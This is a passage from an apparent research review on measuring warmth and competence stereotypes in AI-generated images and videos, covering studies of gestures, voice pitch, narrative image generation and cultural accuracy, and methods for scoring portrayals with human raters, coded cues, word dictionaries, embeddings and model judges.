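Competence is harder to recognise from movement. In *Create your own stimulus*, Koppensteiner, Primes and Stephan (2017) gave 42 people a stick figure based on recordings of German politicians, with sliders for the height, width and speed of its gestures. Participants had to make the figure look, for example, competent or incompetent, or dominant or submissive. They used large gestures for dominance, and fast ones for low friendliness, low trustworthiness and low competence. The slider settings accounted for 54% of the variation between high and low dominance,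 but only 10% of the variation between high and low competence.

Gestures seem to convey far more about the assertive side of competence than about ability, so a woman with small gestures may look less assertive without looking less able. An auditor should record assertiveness and ability separately, and judge ability mainly by what a person manages to do.

A single cue can also affect both warmth and competence. *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction* summarises earlier research that links smiling, nodding and leaning forward to warmth, and open, expansive postures to competence. But in *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, Kraft-Todd, Reinero and colleagues (2017) found that empathic body language raised both ratings in a medical context. A measure that counts nodding only as warmth would therefore miss part of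 its effect.

### Voices

When people in a clip speak, their voices can add to a stereotype or contradict it. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2016) recorded four men and four women saying vowels, then raised or lowered the pitch electronically. Their 50 listeners, 27 of them blind, rated both men and women as more competent when the pitch was lower. A higher pitch made women sound warmer but had no clear effect on how warm men sounded.

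Among sighted listeners, lowering the pitch of the women's voices raised their ratings for competence from 3.50 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale and for trustworthiness from 3.77 to 4.83, but reduced their ratings for warmth from 4.58 to 4.21. Trustworthiness is usually part of warmth, so the lower pitch moved two parts of the same dimension in opposite directions. An auditor who averaged friendliness and trustworthiness could conclude that pitch had little effect.

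Vowels are very different from conversation, and the systematic review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* reports conflicting results for pitch across languages and rating methods. In *Angry, old, male*, speaking speed predicted trust better than the speaker's age, sex or emotion did, and faster speech sounded more trustworthy. Fast gestures had the opposite association in the stick-figure experiment, so an auditor can't interpret "fast" the same way across a whole clip.

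The link between low pitch and dominance also holds for synthetic voices, according to *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence*. Pitch is useful for audits because researchers can measure it in recordings of real people. If a model's female characters had much higher voices than real women of the same age, an auditor could report the exaggeration without asking anyone to rate warmth.

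### Photos, storyboards and comics

In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park and colleagues studied how plots express stereotypes. They took 70 English and 70 Korean prompts from a test of bias in written stories. The prompts cover age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and nationality, religion, and social class. Each describes two people but doesn't say which of them did what. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi, and one of them struggles with the app and ignores the other's advice.

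For each prompt, the researchers asked six image models for a realistic photo, a rough storyboard without text and a four-panel comic, which gave them about 2,400 images. They labelled an image "biased" if it followed the stereotype, for example by showing the grandfather struggling, "counter-biased" if it showed the grandson struggling instead, and "neutral" if it didn't settle the question. One researcher labelled each image, after a trial on 390 images in which the researchers' labels agreed almost perfectly.

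The four proprietary models, from OpenAI and Google, produced biased photos 25.9% of the time. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. On average, the share of biased images was 7.2 points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones. The two open models produced neutral images 93.6% of the time, largely because they often failed to depict the people and situations in the prompt. A model can therefore get a low bias score just because it didn't follow the prompt.

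The rise from photos to comics looks different when the counter-biased images are included. The table averages the published rates for the four proprietary models and both languages, so its figures differ slightly from the overall rates.

| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of non-neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
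| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

Comics had more stereotyped outcomes than photos, but the share of counter-stereotyped outcomes grew even more. Among comics that showed one outcome or the other, the split was close enough to even that chance could explain the difference. Most of the rise in stereotyped outcomes therefore seems to come from comics having more room to show who did what. A photo of two people looking at a phone may not show which of them is struggling, but a four-panel comic usually does.

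Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypical interpretations. Their conclusion describes how many stereotyped images a user would see, but it doesn't show that the models favoured the stereotype more strongly when they had to choose. The last column is also an imperfect comparison, because the prompts that produced a clear answer in photos may differ from those that did in comics. Comparing only prompts with a clear answer in every format would be a better test.

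Text can't easily explain the first increase, since the storyboard prompts asked for no text. It may have contributed to the second, because speech bubbles can state what a drawing only suggests. But comics also differ from rough storyboards in drawing style and storytelling conventions, so a fair test would compare comics with and without words.

Written stories are a partial test of whether plots and words favour stereotypes. From the same prompts, 24% of the stories GPT-5.5 wrote and 31% of those Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote were biased, while 33% and 38% were counter-biased. So a plot told in words doesn't have to favour the stereotype, although these language models may differ from the image models in other ways.

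### Why someone fails

The labels record who fails but not why. In one scenario, an optometrist and a truck driver agree to raise money for their church. One does very well, while the other mixes up dates, forgets tasks and is no help. When the models cast the truck driver as the one who failed, they showed him as confused, struggling or incompetent. When they cast the optometrist in that role, they attributed the failure to a busy schedule or heavy workload.

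Suppose a model made 20 such comics, and the truck driver failed in ten and the optometrist in the other ten. A head count would show equal numbers of each occupation, and ten comics would be labelled biased and ten counter-biased. Viewers could still conclude that truck drivers lack ability and that optometrists are in demand. The prompt describes the failure as muddle and forgetfulness, so the models added the busy schedule as an excuse, and only for optometrists.

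A scenario about dependence produced a similar difference. The models showed a blind person receiving practical help with everyday tasks, and a female nurse as emotionally vulnerable or reliant on a man. Both characters depend on someone, but the nurse's version adds a gender stereotype to a prompt about disability.

The researchers drew these examples from their own reading of the images and didn't report how often each explanation occurred. To measure that, an auditor would need to record who attempts a task, whether they succeed, who helps them, and whether the clip attributes failure to ability, effort or circumstances. Captions and dialogue need separate codes, because words can contradict a stereotype that the picture repeats. In one comic, a job applicant's rejection was explained as "not only because of his facial tattoos".

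### Twenty-four videos

Park and colleagues also made 24 videos with Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. They used three scenarios and four versions of each prompt, including versions that named the two people in reverse order. The table counts the videos that followed the stereotype.

| Stereotype | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The younger job applicant is more creative | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| The blind person depends on others | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
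| The truck driver is incompetent | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Some of Sora's results may reflect the order of the names in the prompt more than stereotypes. Half of its prompts didn't say that this order was irrelevant, and in all six of those videos the first person named got the first role described. If roles were assigned at random, this would happen only once in 64 tries. Veo gave the same person the same role whichever order the prompt used, so its results are better evidence of an association with the people themselves, though they cover only three pairs of people.

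The most distinctive finding is that Veo added canned laughter after the truck driver's failure. Without sound, the clip shows a man making a mistake, but the laughter cues the audience to find him ridiculous. His rumpled checked shirt, baseball cap and unkempt looks added to this impression, while the optometrist wore white and had glasses.

The researchers also contrast a nurse who relies on a supervisor at work with a blind person who needs help making coffee or walking down the street. There is little evidence for this contrast, since the blind person was the more dependent character in only one of eight videos. The case study has only one clip for each combination of scenario, prompt and model, so it can show how a video may express a stereotype but not how often videos do.

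### Depression in a hundred clips

Even a one-word prompt can produce a plot. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave Sora 2 the prompt "Depression" 100 times in November 2025, half in the consumer app and half through the API. Two coders watched every video and recorded settings, objects, each person's apparent demographics, posture and expression, and whether the person was alone, with start and end times for most of these. They also noted whether the mood improved or worsened. They were told to record what they saw, such as a person lying in bed, and not to infer that the person was exhausted.

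The videos were very similar. Most figures were seated (93%), looking down (96%) and alone (98%), and 88% looked 20 to 30 years old. Most scenes took place in bedrooms, and hoodies, windows, beds and rain recurred.

The plots depended on whether the researchers used the model's app or its API. In the app, 39 of 50 videos moved towards hope or relief, compared with 7 of 50 from the API. People stood, walked or floated in 66% of the app's videos and 12% of the API's. The app showed mostly men (68%) and the API mostly women (59%), so an auditor who tested only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. The app processes prompts and applies rules for its social feed, which may explain the happier endings, but the study can't establish the cause.

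Coding the beginning and end of a video separately would distinguish a person who recovers from one who gets worse, which neither an average over all frames nor temporal attribute stability would do. But recovery isn't the same as competence, and coders could count brighter light or more cheerful music as recovery even if the person did nothing. An audit of competence would also have to record whether the person brought about the improvement, received help or did nothing.

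The coders agreed less about facial expression than about posture, which also matters for audits of warmth because several image studies treat a smile as its main sign. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 1.00 for gender, 0.91 for setting and 0.89 for posture, but only 0.49 for facial expression, 0.53 for ethnicity and 0.20 for social class. The researchers dropped the last three from the analysis. Expressions may have been especially hard to tell apart in dim videos of people looking down.

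Flathers and colleagues did not test a comparison prompt, such as "Grief" or "A person", or ask viewers to rate the people in the videos. Their results therefore show that the videos depict depression narrowly, but not how warm or competent this depiction makes depressed people seem.

### Accuracy and stereotypes

In *CultureScore*, Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated videos depict cultures accurately. They scored identity (who appears and what they wear), behaviour (gestures and actions) and context (the setting) separately. They used three models to generate 6,174 videos from 981 descriptions of situations in ten countries. A language model wrote questions about what each video should show, and a vision-language model answered them. One question was whether someone pouring a drink starts with the vessel low, raises it and lowers it again without breaking the stream.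 The answer depends on the order of the frames, unlike a count of people.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompts described all three aspects in detail.

| Model | Identity | Behaviour | Context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 51.3 | about 50 | 69.3 | 56.8 |
| LTX-2 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 62.1 | 51.4 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 41.9 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 51.0 |

Rani and colleagues call behaviour the most challenging aspect, but identity scored lowest for two of the three models. They also asked 45 residents of nine of the countries to rank videos by cultural faithfulness. The residents ranked Veo's highest, although Veo had the lowest average score in the table. Veo did score highest on behaviour, and the researchers suggest that viewers notice behaviour first. Three models are too few to establish that, but the mismatch between the residents' ranking and the average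 scores is a reason to report the three scores separately.

High scores on all three wouldn't mean that a model avoids stereotypes. One identity question is whether a person is wearing a kimono with the left side wrapped over the right. If every Japanese woman in a model's clips wore one that way, each clip could be accurate while the set was a caricature. The test compares one clip at a time with what is typical of a country, but a stereotype also depends on what the other clips leave out. Conversely, a clip of an Indian engineer repairing a turbine might get a greeting gesture wrong without portraying the engineer as cold or incompetent.

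In their ethics statement, Rani and colleagues acknowledge that scoring identity by visible markers risks reinforcing stereotypes, and that their scores reflect majority norms. Depictions of minorities and emigrants whose customs differ from those norms could therefore be scored as errors. An audit of stereotypes could keep the division into identity, behaviour and context but measure different things. For behaviour, it would record whether people from each group lead, help, solve problems or wait for someone else, and how much those roles vary from clip to clip.

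## How can warmth and competence be scored from a video?

An auditor who knows what happens in each clip still needs numerical scores for warmth and competence to compare groups or models. These scores can come from viewers' ratings, counts of visible cues, written descriptions or comparisons of embeddings. The evidence about these methods comes from film clips, still images and text, not from generated video.

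| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | clip and questionnaire | average ratings | raters add their own stereotypes |
| Coded cues | clip and coding sheet | share of clips with each cue | a cue isn't a trait |
| Scored description | text a model writes about the clip | word counts, or positions on two axes | the model may describe the same scene differently for different groups |
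| Embedding comparison | embeddings of the clip and of reference clips | similarity to warm and able examples | clothes, colours and faces affect similarity |

### Human ratings

The most direct method is to have several people watch each clip without seeing the prompt and rate the person shown from 1 to 5 on traits such as "friendly", "sincere", "capable" and "confident", one for each facet of warmth and competence. The average ratings are the portrayal scores used to calculate the slope b, provided that the traits and scale match those in the stereotype survey.

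Respondents to the 2002 surveys reported how society views a group. Raters in an audit should instead judge how the person in the clip comes across, because raters who are asked about society's view may report the stereotype whatever the clip shows. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had people judge messages that language models had written to sound, for example, friendly or unintelligent. They told the raters to judge the messages as others would see them, which reduces the pressure to give socially acceptable answers. In an audit of portrayals, that instruction could lead raters to report the stereotype instead of judging the clip.

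Raters also need a separate answer for clips that give no information about a trait. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) collected ratings for 1,633 pairs of a social media post and a person or group it mentions. Their scale ran from −3 to +3, and 0 could mean either a neutral opinion or no information. If a model mostly showed older men waiting for buses, raters using such a scale would give the men a neutral competence score, even though the clips don't show their ability.

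People agree less about competence than about warmth in that dataset. Four to seven people rated each pair, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and only 0.30 for competence. More raters make the average more reliable:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. If we take the alphas as estimates of r, a reliability of 0.9 would require 6 raters for trust, 9 for sociability and 21 for competence.

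Clips may need fewer raters than posts, since viewers can see what a person does. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 234 film clips on 136 social features, with ten raters per feature. Each participant rated six to eight features, to limit fatigue. The averages of two groups of five raters correlated at .81, which implies a reliability of about .90 for the average of all ten. But many of the features were easy to see, such as crying or lying down, so ratings of competence may be less reliable.

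Ten or more raters per clip are worth paying for when the auditor wants to check an automatic score clip by clip. To estimate a group's average, it is better to spread the same number of ratings over more clips. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, 300 ratings give a standard error about a third smaller when spread over 100 clips than over 30.

No number of raters removes a stereotype they share. Suppose raters see older men as less capable and shift every rating by a fraction s of the stereotype h. The measured score is then:

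m = b·h + s·h = (b + s)·h

With s = 0.3, a model that portrayed every group identically would get a slope of 0.3 instead of 0. The auditor has to remove s to measure how the model portrayed the groups, but should keep it to measure how viewers will see the clips.

Masking faces only partly helps, because hands, clothes and walk can still reveal someone's age, and the mask also hides their smile. Raters could instead read a description of the actions that doesn't mention the person's group, such as "a person pours coffee beside the cup". This works better for competence than for warmth, because people show much of their warmth through their face and voice.

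The cleanest remedy is to compare clips that differ only in the group shown. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this for photographs, with 480 images that cover six occupations and ten demographic groups. The edits changed only facial features related to race and gender, and left the clothes and background alone. These images were used to test models, but the same design could test human raters. Suppose raters give a model's clips of older men 2.4 for competence. If an editor then makes the men look young, new raters give the same clips 2.9. The model's own clips of younger men get 3.7. The total gap is 1.3 points, of which 0.5 comes from the raters' response to age. The remaining 0.8 is the difference between two sets of clips that both show young-looking men, so it comes from what the men do and how they do it.

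Editing a face consistently throughout a clip is harder than editing a photograph, and visible flaws could lower the ratings by themselves. The edit can also change how viewers interpret an action. For example, they may attribute spilled coffee to forgetfulness if the man is old and to a late night if he is young.

### Coded cues

Coders can record what is visible, such as whether the person smiles or slumps, who gives an instruction, and whether anyone follows it. These questions leave less room for a coder's stereotypes than "How capable is he?". The results are the share of each group's clips that show each behavior. For example, older men might give instructions in 5% of their clips and younger men in 20%.

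To turn the shares into a competence score, the auditor has to decide how much each cue counts. A regression on clips that people have also rated can supply the weights:

competence = a + w₁·(completes the task) + w₂·(gives instructions) − w₃·(needs help)

The same cue weights may not fit every group. Viewers might read an order from a man as a sign of ability and the same order from a woman as coldness. If so, the scores would be misleading even with accurate cue counts.

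Expressions are also hard to score because people can read the same clip differently. *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of expression clips prompted by emojis, compares video models with the whole distribution of people's labels as well as with the most common label. An audit could do the same. If 60% of coders see amusement in a face and 40% see contempt, a single label would hide a disagreement that matters for warmth.

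Models can do some of the coding. Santavirta and colleagues compared GPT-4V's ratings of the film clips with average human ratings and found a correlation of .93 for crying but only .27 for ignoring someone. The model was also worse than a single human rater at judging yelling, whispering and physical aggression. It received eight still frames and a transcript, which leave out tone of voice and most of the timing. Judging who gives orders and who obeys is probably more like judging ignoring than judging crying, so an auditor should check a model's ratings of that item before using them. Models that process video and sound may do better.

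### Counting words in a description

A third method turns the clip into text. A vision-language model describes what happens, the auditor removes words that name the group, and a program scores the rest, usually with the dictionaries that Nicolas and colleagues published in 2021. They started with words from the psychological literature and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find related ones. Each word counts as positive or negative for sociability, morality, ability or assertiveness.

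The counts can measure both direction and representativeness. For competence:

direction = (competent − incompetent words) / (competent + incompetent words)

A 50-word description with three competent words and one incompetent word has a direction of 0.5. Its representativeness is 8%, because four of the 50 words relate to competence.

Dictionaries ignore context, so "confused" counts the same in "he isn't confused" as in "he is confused". "Follow" counts against assertiveness, even in "he follows the recipe". Some entries are also poorly suited to video descriptions. "Stubborn" counts as assertive, so "a stubborn old man" would score higher on competence. "Brother" counts as sociable, so a clip could score higher on warmth because its description mentions a family relationship.

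The model that describes the video is a larger concern, because its word choice can depend on a person's race and gender. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of synthetic images that were nearly identical except for the person's race, gender or physical traits. They used the dictionaries to analyse one model's answers. White men appeared in 8% of the images but received the most competence words in 29% of the sets. The model used 2.67 times as many competence words for white male engineers as for Black male engineers. For Middle Eastern, Latino and Black people, it used more competence words for women than for men.

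Since the images in a set were so similar, most of these differences must come from the describing model. An auditor who used that model to score a video generator could find a stereotype in clips that had none. The question probably made this worse by asking for five keywords about "people like the person in this image", which is close to asking for a stereotype. "Describe what the person does" would be safer.

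A model may also refuse to answer for some images. GPT-4V refused the keyword question for 23.4% of images of obese men and 21.1% of images of obese women, compared with 2% or less for old, young or thin people. If a model refuses mainly when its answer would be unflattering, the remaining descriptions will be more favorable to the group than the full set would have been.

### Separating warmth from competence

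Embeddings can be used to score words that no dictionary lists. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko introduced this approach in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021), two years before their study of image generators. They averaged the embeddings of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words separately, then used the averages to define a warmth axis and a competence axis. In a test on 3,159 words not used to build the axes, the method with the best embeddings gave the correct sign to 85.0% of warmth words and 85.8% of competence words. It also placed 67% of 24 stereotyped groups in the quadrant that surveys predicted.

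They used only the words people associated with each group and left out the group's name, because embeddings of names carry stereotypes of their own. An auditor should delete "elderly" and "grandfather" from a description for the same reason. However, each word belonged to only one dimension, so the word test couldn't show whether "friendly" also scored as competent.

That is a real risk, because "friendly" and "capable" both praise people and tend to have similar embeddings. The cosine d between the two axes measures the overlap. If w and c are the amounts of warmth and competence in a description, the raw scores mix them:

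raw warmth = w + d·c

raw competence = c + d·w

Solving for w and c separates them:

w = (raw warmth − d·raw competence) / (1 − d²)

c = (raw competence − d·raw warmth) / (1 − d²)

Suppose the axes have a cosine of 0.5 and a description scores 0.60 for warmth and 0.45 for competence. Then:

w = (0.60 − 0.5 × 0.45) / 0.75 = 0.50

c = (0.45 − 0.5 × 0.60) / 0.75 = 0.20

More than half of the raw competence score came from warmth. Without this step, an auditor can miss a mixed stereotype. If the man in the kitchen has w = 0.6 and c = −0.2, his raw scores are 0.50 for warmth and 0.10 for competence, and the auditor would report him as warm and slightly competent.

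The correction can also create a correlation between the scores. If embeddings varied equally in all directions, with no link between warmth and competence, raw scores on these axes would correlate at 0.5 and separated scores at −0.5. An auditor could mistake the positive correlation for general favouritism and the negative one for mixed stereotypes. The cosine and both sets of scores are therefore worth reporting.

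There is also no correct correlation between warmth and competence to aim for. In Ayesh and colleagues' human ratings, competence correlated at .67 with trust and .68 with sociability, probably in part because many of the posts praised or attacked politicians. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) found negative correlations, from −.16 to −.56, in six language models' ratings of 34 regional identities.

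In *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the separation to descriptions of images. They generated 18,360 images of people in 102 occupations, in sets meant to differ only in gender, race or colour, and asked eight vision-language models to "describe this person objectively". Descriptions of men scored lower on competence than descriptions of women in seven of the eight models, and higher on warmth in six.

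This reverses the familiar stereotype, and the reason is unclear. The models may really describe women as more capable. But in the competence analysis, the words most typical of pictures of men included "distinguished" and "intellectual", while those for women included "graceful" and "beauty". The researchers read these lists as support for the scores, although the lists seem to contradict them. In the warmth analysis, the women's list did include "confident" and "strong". The separation formula could also contribute. With a cosine of 0.8, if men's raw scores were 0.02 higher than women's on warmth and 0.01 higher on competence, the formula would give men a higher warmth score but a lower competence score.

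Choi and colleagues found almost no correlation (.014) between their competence score and the sentiment of the text, and they take this as a sign that the score measures something different. But random numbers would also show almost no correlation with sentiment. In Ayesh and colleagues' study, where people rated posts, competence and sentiment correlated at .61. Comparing the score with human ratings of the picture descriptions would be a better test.

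Colour affected the scores too. Blue pictures scored lower on competence than red ones in all eight models, and higher on warmth. A video generator that showed one group in blue clothes more often could appear to stereotype it.

### Asking a model for the rating

An auditor can ask a vision-language model, "How capable does this person seem, from 1 to 5?" without first describing the video in text. In a study by Santavirta and colleagues, GPT-4V's ratings of film clips correlated at .74 with the human average across all features, compared with .66 for a single person and .81 for a group of five. The researchers averaged five runs of the model, which improved the match.

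A model's average score over many features can hide a poor score on one of them. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared models' and people's ratings of emotional pictures, and expressed each result as a percentage of the agreement among people. The best model reached over 98% for valence (how pleasant a picture is) but only 56% to 68% for arousal (how stirring it is). A model that recognises pleasant pictures may therefore be poor at recognising competence.

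Competence was also the hardest dimension for language models in the post dataset. GPT-4o matched the human score exactly for 43% of the posts on trust, 44% on sociability and 34% on competence, and came within a point for 91%, 92% and 80%. A much smaller model that Ayesh and colleagues trained on human ratings did slightly better on competence, with an exact match for 36% of the posts and a score within a point for 86%. Newer models may improve on these results, but raters agree so little that the human scores are an imprecise standard.

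Models can also rate people too favorably. Deas and McKeown prompted three small language models for an impression of a user, based on messages written to suggest particular traits. When the question was "What is your impression of me?", the responses were mostly "warm" and "competent", and matched the intended trait little more often than chance. When the question was about the writer of a text, the responses matched the intended trait 62% to 81% of the time for warmth and 60% to 65% for competence. A judge that rates everyone as capable would hide differences between groups, so the auditor should include some clips of obvious failure and coldness to see whether the ratings drop.

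Instructing a model to answer as raters of different backgrounds may not replace a diverse panel. In a small pilot with two models, *Visual Affect Analysis* found that adding raters' demographic background to the prompt generally made the models' ratings match the raters' own less closely.

### Adapting VEAT

The fourth method compares embeddings directly, without using text. An auditor could replace the pleasant and unpleasant clips in Sun and colleagues' VEAT with warm and cold ones, then with clips of competent and incompetent people. Each clip would get a warmth score and a competence score, calculated the same way as VEAT's pleasantness score. The auditor would then separate the two scores as above.

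A prompt for "a competent person" tends to return men, so a score based on reference clips made from it would partly measure resemblance to men. It would be better to prompt for behaviour and use the same mix of people in the competent and incompetent clips. For example, people from each group could put up a shelf that holds in the competent clips and one that collapses in the incompetent clips. Clothes and rooms should match too, given how much white coats distorted Sun and colleagues' gender score for doctors.

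Lichtenberg and colleagues used text for the reference points in their study of disability. They subtracted the average CLIP embedding of cold descriptions from that of warm ones, did the same for competence, and measured how far each image lay along the two directions. Using text avoids the problem of who appears in the reference clips. They didn't separate the two directions, but any overlap would tend to hide a mixed stereotype, so it is unlikely to explain why they found one.

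CLIP's own associations with faces are a problem for both versions. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on 18,000 synthetic faces that varied independently in age, gender, race, smile, lighting and pose. They measured how much closer each face was to a prompt such as "a photo of a friendly person" than to the same prompt without the adjective. They needed this baseline because even the neutral prompt had higher similarity to faces of Asian women and lower similarity to faces of Black men.

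Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. Black women received the lowest competence scores of any group when they frowned and the highest when they smiled most. Competence scores fell with age for Black and White women but stayed roughly constant for men. So if a video model showed a young woman and an old woman doing the same job equally well, CLIP might still score the older one as less competent. Some of CLIP's age patterns differed from those in human studies. These patterns became hard to see in two collections of ordinary photographs, where smiles, light and pose varied freely, so a test on uncontrolled pictures could miss them.

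VEAT averages a video's frames, which discards their order. This also matters more for competence than for pleasantness, because the order of events can show whether someone put up a shelf or knocked it down. An encoder trained on video could preserve that order, but its embeddings may not capture what people notice. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, asked 245 people which of three clips of social interactions was the odd one out. Embeddings of one-sentence captions explained 13.4% of the variation in how similar people found the clips, slightly more than the best standard video encoder (12.4%). Because people disagreed with each other, the most any model could explain was 21.3%. After training on people's judgements of other clips, one video encoder reached 17.2%. For an audit, this suggests that a video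 encoder needs training on human judgements to add much beyond a good caption.

VEAT's validation covered only pleasantness, so a version adapted to warmth and competence would need its own validation. One test would be to film the same actors in four versions of a task: warm and able, warm and unable, cold and able, and cold and unable. Each score should change with the trait it measures and stay the same when only the other trait changes. The scores should also track human ratings among people of the same group, and stay stable when only clothes, lighting or apparent group changes.

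### When one biased model judges another

A video generator and the model that scores it are usually trained on similar material, so they may share stereotypes. If a judge detected only which group a person belonged to, such as older people, and returned the survey's scores for that group, its ratings would match human stereotypes perfectly. The slope b would then be 1 for every video generator, including one that portrayed all groups alike. Agreement with surveys is therefore no evidence that a judge works. The judge also has to distinguish between members of the same group, such as more and less capable older men. An auditor can test this by correlating its ratings with human ratings within each group.

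A high correlation within groups still isn't enough, because a judge could rank older men correctly but rate all of them half a point too low. Matched clips, which differ only in the apparent group, reveal this kind of error. If the score changes between them, the difference comes from the judge. The test has to use the same question as the audit, because the study of edited photographs found that the differences models showed between groups varied substantially with the task.

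A second model isn't an independent check if it was trained on similar data. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark of whether vision-language models judge things like trustworthiness and qualifications from a face alone, uses a language model to evaluate some of the answers for bias, and that evaluator also needs checking. Dividing the work helps more. One model lists the actions and another scores the list without seeing the person, although the first model may still use kinder verbs for some groups.

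Human ratings of a random sample from each group can correct the remaining error:

corrected average = model's average for all clips + average of (human − model) in the sample

Suppose a model gives 500 clips of older men an average competence of 2.9 and 500 clips of younger men an average of 3.7. In samples of 50 clips per group, people rate the older men 0.5 higher than the model does and the younger men 0.1 lower. The corrected averages are 3.4 and 3.6, so the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. If the differences between human and model ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, the corrections alone give that gap a standard error of about 0.14, so the auditor couldn't rule out a gap of zero.

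The correction only brings the model's scores closer to those of the people who rated the sample. If those raters also see older men as less capable, the corrected scores will reflect that stereotype. The sample should therefore include some matched clips, because their ratings would show how much of the remaining 0.2 comes from the raters.

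## Do warmth and competence predict which groups models caricature?

Survey ratings of warmth and competence match some of the caricatures researchers have found in AI models, such as smiling, seated older people, but not others. Several of these matches have a simpler explanation that fits just as well, for example that one visible detail is enough to identify the group.

Fiske and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model to describe what people believe, not what AI models generate. The table lists predictions rather than findings, and they follow from the theory only with added assumptions.

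| Prediction | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The further survey respondents place a group from "a person", the more models exaggerate it | more exaggeration for homeless people than for blue-collar workers |
| Mixed stereotypes | Models push a group up on one dimension and down on the other | older people look warmer and less able than in the surveys |
| Low on both | Models show these groups most negatively and make their members most alike | every homeless person sits slumped on a pavement |

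The predictions about distance and mixed stereotypes both assume that the slope b is above 1, so that a model exaggerates stereotypes in proportion to their size. If b is 1.5 on both dimensions, and respondents rate older people 0.7 points above "a person" in warmth and 0.8 below in competence, the clips would show them 1.05 above and 1.2 below, exaggerating the stereotype by 0.35 and 0.4 points. For a group only 0.2 points from "a person", the exaggeration would be 0.1. Both predictions fail if b is below 1.

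The prediction for groups low on both warmth and competence is shakier. A model that copied the surveys would already show homeless people negatively, so only clips more negative than the surveys would count as exaggeration. There isn't much room for that on a five-point scale, since the low cluster in the 2002 surveys averaged 1.97 for competence. The claim that members look alike needs a further assumption, because the theory concerns average beliefs about a group, not how varied its members seem. Cuddy and colleagues found that people tend to avoid and neglect these groups. Members might look alike if, as a result, most pictures of them in the training data came from outsiders who photograph the same few situations, but that is a guess.

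### Distance from the middle

The most direct comparison between models and a survey used text models. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people how society views women, men, gay men, lesbians, and bisexual, heterosexual and nonbinary people, and put similar questions to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 2. The survey respondents rated women as warmest and men as most competent. They rated nonbinary people as least competent and as less warm than most other groups.

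GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 ranked the groups in much the same order but placed them closer together. The human averages ran from about 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and the models' from about 3 to 4. These ranges suggest that b was nearer 0.5 than 1.5, and so that these models weakened the stereotypes. Gemini's ratings matched the surveys less closely, and the groups it rated as warmer were mostly the ones it rated as less competent.

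Training chatbots to be agreeable may explain the narrow range. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) had three models list the characteristics that Americans associate with 87 social categories. On a scale from −1 to 1, the characteristics averaged 0.19 and 0.26 for the two chatbots, ChatGPT and Mixtral. They averaged −0.03 for a version of Llama 3 without chatbot training, which didn't differ significantly from neutral. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if a video service has had similar training, its slope could fall below 1 for reasons unrelated to any particular group.

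The same models were less restrained when Ostrow and Lopez asked them for stories and character descriptions. A nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", a lesbian character faced discrimination all her life, and villagers condemned a bisexual character as a threat to their morals. The models often used words about struggle for all three groups. This resembles caricature because the character's identity dominates the plot, but a character who faces hardship, such as a brave outcast, could still score well on both warmth and competence. The researchers picked these passages by reading, and nobody rated the characters, so the size of the effect is unclear.

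A study of faces had a result that we would not have expected from the surveys. In *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions* (Lawrence, 2025), 81 Canadian undergraduates wrote down their first impressions of 72 faces, half of them photographs and half generated by a version of Stable Diffusion. The faces were of Asian, Black and White men and women looking angry or happy. Two coders scored each answer as −1, 0 or +1 for warmth and for dominance, which is close to the assertive side of competence.

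Angry generated faces seemed warmer than angry real ones in five of the six groups, but colder for Black women. When Lawrence combined angry and happy faces, Black women were also the only group whose generated faces seemed more dominant than the photographs. Yet respondents in the 2002 surveys rated Black people near the middle on both warmth and competence, and Asians as competent but less warm. The generator made angry Asian women seem warmer, though it should have made Asian faces seem colder if distance from the middle predicted caricature.

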